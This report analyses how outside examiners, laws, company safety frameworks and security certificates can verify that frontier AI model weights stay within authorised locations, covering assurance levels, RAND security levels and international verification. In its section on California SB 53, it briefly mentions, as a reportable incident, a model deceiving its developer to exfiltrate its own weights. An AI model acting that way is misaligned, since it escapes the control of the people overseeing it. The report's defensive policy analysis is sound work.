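| AAL-2 | A search of sampled machines for unlisted copies; sampled access logs; the key server's log; attacks by a professional team, from outside and with an insider's login | Inspections of sampled enclaves, chips and staff-vetting files; attacks by a team that starts with control of a serving machine |
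| AAL-3 | The examiner's own counters on every exit; live records of key releases; power to inspect any site; repeated attack tests over several years | Government-led attacks using unknown software flaws; records of where every chip and encryption device came from |
| AAL-4 | Several separately chosen teams; unannounced visits; logs that reveal tampering; rewards for staff who report hidden copies | Destructive tests of sampled chips; mathematical proofs for the devices and code at the exits; attacks on the examiners' own monitors |

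For the OC3 claim, the largest gain probably comes from moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2. Companies can already hire teams that imitate OC3 attackers, so an AAL-2 test can be fairly similar to the attack in the claim. AAL-3 extends the finding to places outside the sample and to later months.

AAL-4 mainly helps if the developer might be lying, for instance by hiding a cluster that holds its own copy of the weights. A customer who trusts the developer's honesty but not its competence could reasonably accept AAL-2 or AAL-3. The claim would cover only OC3 attackers, such as criminals, at any assurance level, so even agreement among four separate teams would not show whether a state could steal the weights.

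The OC5 claim is much harder to support. An AAL-1 examiner could quickly reject it, for example after finding an internet connection in a supposedly isolated enclave. But the examiner would learn little from a few weeks of reading and testing about whether a 1,000-person operation with several years to work would fail.

Even AAL-3 falls short against an OC5 attacker, who may be able to compromise monitors and tamper with hardware in ways it can miss. Strength and confidence are separate measures but not fully independent, because the methods that make an attacker hard to stop can also make the examination unreliable. AAL-4 addresses both gaps, but it can still miss techniques its designers don't know about, and OC5 attackers have skills years ahead of public knowledge.

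Some of the protection is also missing or unproven. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues raises doubts about staff vetting. It also calls for screening outside data for hidden attacks on the models, but acknowledges that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. For the encryption devices on links between sites, it requires at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a standard not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. An examiner could therefore confirm that a developer had installed the right device without knowing whether a state could break it.

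Today, an examiner reporting honestly on the OC5 claim would list the measures they confirmed and the attacks that remain open, and would not give an overall pass.

### Why two companies cannot share one ranking

Alder and Birch are invented companies. Alder claims SL4 and has had an AAL-1 examination, while Birch claims SL3 and has had an AAL-3 examination. The figures below are also invented. They are based on the assumption that if either company's claim is false, its system would stop 30% of OC3 operations and 5% of OC4 operations.

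| | Alder: SL4, lightly examined | Birch: SL3, deeply examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true | 60% | 95% |
| OC3 operations stopped if it is true | 95% | 80% |
| OC4 operations stopped if it is true | 80% | 20% |
| Overall chance of stopping an OC3 operation | 69% | 78% |
| Overall chance of stopping an OC4 operation | 50% | 19% |

The overall figures average over the two possibilities. For Alder and OC3, this is 60% of 95 plus 40% of 30, which gives 69%.

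An insurer worried mostly about criminals and dishonest staff would prefer Birch. A defence ministry worried about foreign intelligence services would prefer Alder, though it might find a 50% chance unacceptable. Adding the two level numbers into a single score would give Alder 5 and Birch 6, which would rank Birch first for both readers.

The companies also need different remedies. Alder should get a deeper examination, which might confirm SL4 without any change to its defences, or might find a hole in them. Birch already has a fairly reliable answer, so it would gain little from another audit. It has to build stronger protection to stop state attackers.

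A certificate should therefore state both levels and the scope they apply to. Otherwise, a developer could score very well on both scales for one small room and leave most copies of its weights unexamined.

### Whether levels reward paperwork

Under Common Criteria, much of the difference between a low EAL and a high one is the amount and formality of the design evidence the vendor supplies. A vendor could spend a year writing better descriptions of a product without making it harder to attack. AI developers could likewise improve their security policies and network diagrams without making their weights harder to steal.

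This objection is strong against AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on the company's own statements, but weaker against AAL-2, where they must base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. Documents can also make an attack test more demanding, because a laboratory that has read the design and source code can look for weaknesses it would probably never find from outside.

A certifier of weights could set minimum tests for each level, so that a developer with excellent documents would still fail if its weights could easily be taken out. For example, it could refuse to award AAL-2 unless the examiner had searched machines for unlisted copies and someone had tried to get a dummy file out.

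### Whether RAND's levels are firm enough

RAND built its benchmarks by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A defence against a particular attack generally went into the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack. The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions.

RAND reports that experts disagreed about some measures that a weights certificate would rely on. They had a heated debate about limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought this an incredibly useful defence that would barely hinder legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit as low as a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

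An examiner could still use the levels if the certificate separates facts from interpretation. The certificate could list the measures and test results as findings, name the benchmark version, and give the security level as the examiner's judgement. If RAND or another body later moved a measure from SL3 to SL4, readers could reinterpret the findings without a new examination.

RAND defines SL5 by what could "plausibly be claimed". An examiner could establish with very high confidence that such a claim is plausible even if it is false. An AAL-4 result for SL5 would therefore not mean very high confidence that states would fail to steal the weights. Certifying that would require a stronger definition than RAND's, and nobody currently knows how to test one.

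### Whether one level hides the weakest part

An attacker can choose where to attack, so strong protection in one place does not make up for weak protection in another. Suppose a developer has SL4 protection against remote hacking but only SL2 protection against bribery. The developer's average is SL3, but a criminal group that bribes an engineer faces only the SL2 defences. RAND likewise says that more investment against one of its nine categories of attack does not compensate for a gap in another.

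Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can mislead people about a company's overall security even when its findings about the part it examined are correct. Two are especially relevant to weights. Auditors may examine the flagship model while a research version, or a copy in a customer's data centre, has weaker protection. They may also find excellent security around the public service while the training machines and stored weights behind it remain exposed.

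The simplest approach is to report the lowest level found in any category, along with the full list of levels. The developer above would get SL2 overall, and the list would show that bribery is the reason. This rule gives the developer a reason to fix its worst weakness first, though it may seem harsh.

Small doubts about each category add up. If an examiner is 95% confident about each of RAND's nine categories, and the chances of error are independent, the chance of being right about all nine is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63%. To be 95% confident overall, the examiner would need about 99.4% confidence in each category. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but a developer with nine good reports still cannot claim as much confidence in the whole boundary as in each part.

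Common Criteria has a separate set of assurance packages for products built from parts that laboratories have already evaluated. A system that protects weights would need the same kind of evaluation. For example, weights could be exposed on the connection between an encryption device and an accelerator even if different laboratories had certified each device.

### Whether a system that changes weekly can reach a high level

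High assurance levels suit products that stay the same. Under the EU scheme, a vendor must promise that the products it sells as certified are strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined, and a certificate can normally last up to five years. A developer that changes its serving software every week could not make that promise for long. It would change the software about 13 times during a three-month examination.

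Developers may also be unable to reach a high assurance level for a system that already exists. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level that vendors are likely to find economical for an existing product line, and EAL7 is in practice limited to products with a narrow security function that suits mathematical analysis. Thiergart and colleagues likewise want developers to prepare the buildings and hardware for SL5 years ahead, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

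A partial solution is to examine in depth only the stable parts that protect the weights, such as the loader and the key server. If these parts confine the weights regardless of what the rest of the software does, the developer could keep changing that software every week. Established schemes face a milder version of this problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the EU scheme's rules on product series and on keeping certificates valid as products change.

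For everything else, an examiner would need the continuous monitoring of AAL-3. This could work for a serving fleet but would be much harder for training, where researchers constantly change code that has direct access to the weights. A developer could qualify for AAL-3 for serving and AAL-1 for training, and the certificate should show both.

### Why a rival government would need the most confidence

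A customer's examiner can usually assume that the developer wants to keep its weights inside the boundary, but a rival government cannot. If two governments agree that a dangerous model will stay in named data centres, the host government may secretly want to run a copy elsewhere or give one to an ally. It may also control the guards, cables and logs, so it could be an OC5 attacker with legitimate access to the building.

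Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly assume that well-resourced states might try to cheat. They ask how countries such as the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They concentrate on three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a test was run on the right model.

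Keeping weights in one place would also help inspectors monitor every running copy of a model, which some agreements would require. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and monitoring it closely. If a copy left the data centre, someone could run it elsewhere without the inspectors knowing, so each government would rely on the other's weight security to know whether the agreement was working.

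Brundage and colleagues judge that a very sceptical reader would not accept AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They created AAL-4 partly for agreements between the United States and China, and borrowed the idea of very high assurance from arms control. An AAL-4 conclusion must hold even if a highly resourced party uses every opportunity to cheat. They suggest audit teams may need members from several countries.

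Hardware alone cannot yet provide this confidence. Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not be secure enough against states. One of their proposals would verify a chip's approximate location by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Most of the methods they review need years of research.

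Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, if governments have the political will to allow it. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could reveal things that no sensor records, such as an order to copy a model at night.

Chips are much easier to count than copies of weights. They are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas the published files of Kimi K3 would fit on one portable drive. Governments might therefore try to limit the chips available to run a hidden copy, instead of proving that no such copy exists. This could prevent large-scale use, but running one copy of K3 takes only about eight accelerators. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount for training, so a system built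 to catch hidden training could easily miss eight.

They also propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code. The limit resembles an egress limit for weights, but a connection too slow for training might still leak a full copy of the weights over several months. An agreement about weights would therefore need its own, probably lower cap, and the host government could not have sole control of the device that enforces it.

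The host might also refuse a thorough examination, because what the inspectors learned could help their own government steal the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with another of their methods, in which inspectors re-run part of a country's computing work to check that it matches what the country declared. This would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

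## What laws, company commitments and existing certificates cover

Most people who want assurance about a developer's weights cannot send their own inspectors. At the end of 2026, they can turn to a few laws, the developers' safety policies and some general security certificates. None of these is enough to support a statement that the weights have stayed inside an authorised boundary, though several cover part of the evidence. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

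### The laws side by side

| Law or code | Does it cover weights? | Attacker or standard | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes. The code has measures for unreleased weights. | The developer sets a security goal, which has to include non-state outsiders and insiders. | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where needed |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if they are "unreleased" | None | State officials, with no duty to have an audit | The developer's framework, with redactions |
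| New York RAISE Act | Probably, since it shares California's template | Probably none | State officials, with no duty to have an audit | The developer's account of how it manages risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very probably, through its cybersecurity requirement | Probably none | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| California SB 813 | Not by name | The state has until 2028 to set criteria for auditors. | Auditors that the state designates, if a developer chooses to hire one | The state's criteria |
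| California AB 1405 | It regulates auditors, not developers. | Rules on auditors' independence | A state agency, from 2029 | A register of auditors |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification. The California, New York and EU rules generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, and Illinois adds a check by an outside party.

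### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

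The act's requirement covers dishonest employees as well as outside thieves, and sabotage as well as copying. But the act does not specify which attackers the measures should stop. A developer that promised in its framework to keep out amateurs, and did so, would seem to have met the requirement.

The act also does not define "unreleased". The sensible reading is weights that the developer has not published, which would include the weights of a model that customers use over the internet. A narrower reading would cover only models not yet on the market and exclude some of the weights most worth stealing.

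Read literally, the act also excludes checkpoints saved before training passes the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one whose training has passed that threshold. In a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, every checkpoint from the first half would be excluded, although a thief with enough chips could finish the training.

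A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report a theft under that definition if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly. A separate definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and it requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk but no injury. The developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to exfiltrate its own weights, even if it would not have to report a person who stole the same weights.

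An outsider therefore cannot treat the absence of a report as evidence that nobody has stolen the weights. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish only anonymised and combined information about them.

The published framework may not reveal much either. Developers can redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could fall under all four. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An examiner with legal access could later compare it with the published version.

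SB 53 helps people who rely on a developer's public statements. It bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine for breaking a framework at $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. It also says that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

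### The EU code of practice

The EU's rules come closest to requiring developers to say where their model weights are. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

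A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. For unreleased weights, the code's measures include encryption, access monitoring, confidential computing where appropriate, and an internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objective.

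An auditor of weights would first ask for that register, which is not public. But the developer compiles it, so the auditor would still have to look for unlisted copies.

The code is also stricter than California about reporting thefts. A company must tell the AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including exfiltration of the weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A clean record with the AI Office is therefore slightly better evidence that weights have not been stolen than a clean record in California, although it still covers only thefts the company has noticed.

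### Whether an Illinois audit would reach the weights

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues consider the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

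Weight security very probably falls within these audits. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the developer's framework, but does not mention weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act closely follows California's definitions and structure. An earlier version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as California's law, and a framework that followed this definition would have a part on protecting weights.

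The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, according to *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. The result therefore depends heavily on how the framework is worded. Suppose one company promises to "limit access to model weights to staff with a business need", while another promises to list every copy, including checkpoints, and to search its machines for unlisted copies each quarter. The first could pass after the auditor reads a policy and samples some access logs. The second could fail for missing one search, even though its weights are probably safer.

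An audit of this kind therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Before any audit duty existed, Stelling and colleagues found many vague phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", attached to important decisions. A regulator could counter this by specifying a minimum set of promises about weights, such as a complete inventory and a yearly attempt to get a dummy file out of authorised storage.

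According to Carahsoft, the deadline for publishing a summary and a redacted version of the audit report is 30 days. Publication would let customers compare what different auditors examined, but they could not sue under the act over an incorrect report, because the act creates no private right of action.

Even a good Illinois report would show only that the company had kept its promises, not how strong the protection is.

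### Who may audit in California

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Senate sponsor's press release, and the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or have an audit.

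If a developer commissioned an audit, it could include weight security, because SB 813 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework for securing weights. The developer would have some reason to pay for an audit, because one done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from its model.

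The developer can pay the auditor market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. When assessing an auditor's independence, the agency must consider conflicts of interest and whether the developer has any control over the auditor's conclusions. It must also create a procedure for suspending auditors for reasons that include cybersecurity lapses. The law does not mention weights, but this rule is useful for protecting them because auditors are themselves targets.

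AB 1405 will go further by allowing only registered auditors to offer, sell or conduct the audits it covers from 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Each audit report will need a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements. This statement is an attestation in the accountants' sense, and it covers how the auditor worked but does not establish where the weights are.

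Lawmakers weakened one of the bill's safeguards. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore give it a favourable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

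Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, the same day California's auditor criteria are due and a year before the register. So the first Illinois auditors will have to work out how to examine weight security with little help from California.

### Two federal measures

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires and to apply them through its contracts. Developers would therefore face these requirements as suppliers, and a contract for one model would not necessarily cover a company's other models or their checkpoints.

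Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls could examine how a company protects its weights. However, the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that excluded weights from the audit would face no penalty under it.

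### What the companies promise

The state laws rely heavily on frameworks the companies write themselves. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The table gives the four largest developers' security commitments as Stelling and colleagues found them in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with version 3.0.

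| Company | Attacker or standard | Measures the framework describes | Outside check on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It defined a security threshold for its ASL-3 standard but not for ASL-4. | Detailed for ASL-2; only broad outcomes for ASL-3 | It expected independent audits but had not made them mandatory. |
| OpenAI | It gave no threshold for sufficient security. | Detailed for models with "High" capability; not for "Critical" | Independent security audits for "High" models; no detail for "Critical" |
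| Google DeepMind | RAND's security levels, matched to what a model can do | It tested its own measures. | It described no substantial process. |
| Meta | At the highest level, only a small number of experts have access. | Very little detail | It described no substantial process. |

Anthropic and OpenAI were more specific about how they would protect less capable models than more capable ones. This is understandable, because companies know how to protect today's systems but are still working out how to protect the next ones. However, an auditor would have the fewest written commitments to check for the most capable models, which are also the most worth stealing.

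Stelling and colleagues also looked for quantitative containment thresholds, meaning measurable statements of how well a company has to protect its models from theft, such as "No more than 10 GB will leave the enclave in a year". Only two of the 12 companies scored above 0%. One was Google DeepMind, which scored 50% because it referred to RAND's levels.

Even that score seems generous, because RAND's levels name an opponent but give no measurement that a defence can pass or fail.

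Some companies did better on other criteria. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for describing in words how secure its models should be, including against state-sponsored attackers. Amazon had the highest score for the security measures themselves, 74%. Its framework names the encryption standard it uses and a key management service with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, which covers the keys but not the decrypted weights.

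Amazon also scored highest, at 50%, for evidence that its measures would be good enough, because it checks some of them with formal mathematical methods. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders verify their security, and each scored 25%.

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. A company could therefore invite an independent tester to examine a model and still withhold an unwelcome finding.

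The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. xAI scored 0% for its security measures because it stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Its weights may be well guarded, but an outsider could not tell from the framework, which is a fair criticism of the framework as evidence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, so small differences between companies mean little.

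The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks also allowed each company to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that its model would add little risk if another company had already developed a similarly dangerous one without equivalent safeguards. An auditor could therefore find that the required level of weight security had fallen even though nothing inside the company had changed.

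There is little public evidence that the companies keep these promises. The dispute over whether Anthropic's commitment covered its cloud providers' staff ended with assurances from Anthropic employees, and no outside examiner settled it.

### What the certificates attest

Developers and cloud companies often point to general security certificates, which are older than frontier AI. These certificates involve an outside examination, but it does not cover where model weights are located.

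| Certificate or scheme | What it attests | How it treats weights | Who checks | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The controls a company described met set criteria, on one date (Type I) or over a period (Type II). | Only if they are in the system described | An independent accounting firm | Usually a confidential report for customers |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company has a working system for managing information security risks. | As one kind of information to protect | A certification body | A certificate with a stated scope |
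| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working system for managing its development or use of AI. | No rule about where they are | A certification body | A certificate with a stated scope |
| FedRAMP | A cloud service meets the US government's security requirements for federal data. | Only if they are inside the assessed service | An independent assessor and the government | A public listing |
| HITRUST AI certification | A deployed AI system meets up to 44 security requirements. | It covers access to models and encryption of stored AI assets. | An external assessor and HITRUST | Whatever the company shares |
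| Cloud Security Alliance AI controls | An auditor examined a developer's controls against the alliance's list. | It calls for signed and version-controlled weights and checkpoints. | The auditor | The list and the auditing guidelines |

These schemes do not specify how capable an attacker the weights must withstand. HITRUST, an American certification body for information security, comes closest with a list of 13 threats, including the extraction and theft of models. But the list does not distinguish between theft attempts by a student and those by a state intelligence service.

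The main difficulty with SOC 2 is scope, because the company describes its own system and the accountant gives an opinion on what it describes. A developer could commission a report that covers the service that answers customers' questions but leaves out the training cluster. The report could be accurate even if an old checkpoint sat unprotected on a research machine. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has the same limit. If it names a site in its scope, the management system applies there, but copies of the weights may still exist elsewhere.

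The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain a developer's SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that the training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems are within the reports' scope. They also tell auditors to get a full inventory of the models the developer made or changed during the audit period, including fine-tuned ones, and compare it with the training logs and deployment records.

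Comparing the logs with the inventory would provide useful evidence about weights, because a training run that appears only in the logs may have left unlisted files behind. The comparison would miss a copy somebody made by hand. The guidelines also have auditors check for signatures on weights and checkpoints, but the signatures do not show where copies are.

To protect the government's data, FedRAMP draws a boundary around each service it approves. If a developer runs a model for federal agencies inside that boundary, the controls also protect that copy of the weights, but they don't restrict where the developer keeps other copies.

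HITRUST's certificate is the only one in the table designed specifically for the security of AI systems. According to HITRUST's *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification*, it is for organisations that deploy AI systems. Developers cannot get it for development alone, because HITRUST does not certify software that is "built but not installed". A frontier company could qualify for the service it runs, but the certificate would not cover the training stage, where checkpoints of the weights accumulate.

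In one of HITRUST's examples, a software vendor builds a product on OpenAI's GPT-4o without doing any training. The vendor counts as an AI provider and can seek HITRUST's AI security certificate, relying on OpenAI for some of the controls. It could therefore hold the certificate without ever possessing the weights of the model it uses.

HITRUST's requirements also include backing up AI assets. A backup protects a company against losing its model, but it is also another copy that someone could steal. An assessor can treat backups simply as good practice for a general security certificate, but would have to treat each new one as an addition to the boundary for a certificate about weights.

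SOC 2 could still cover part of a statement about weights. If a developer stated in its system description that weights exist only at listed sites and that it searches for unlisted copies every month, the accountant would have to examine the controls behind those claims. A Type II report could then support the claim that the controls worked during the period it covers. The report would be stronger than most developers' frameworks, but the accountant would need help from people who know how to search an accelerator cluster.

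### Outside estimates of present security

Companies do not publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some others still seemed much lower.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 members from across the industry. This role probably gave her better information than most outsiders have, and also a reason to stress how much work remained. The estimate included no evidence about any particular company, so a customer could not use it to choose between companies.

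The estimate is also old. By RAND's timetable for its SL3 controls, a company that started in mid-2025 could have finished by now, but the estimate doesn't show whether any did.

Thiergart also mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres. If that was true of a frontier model, either the authorised boundary included researchers' bags and homes or the weights were outside it. An auditor can check whether weights are on these devices much more easily than they can check a security level, and this would be a sensible place for the first Illinois audits to start.

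In the same talk, she suggested rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. A government that did this would need an examiner who could tell an SL4 company from an SL3 one. Neither an Illinois audit of a company's own promises nor a SOC 2 report would establish which level a company had reached.
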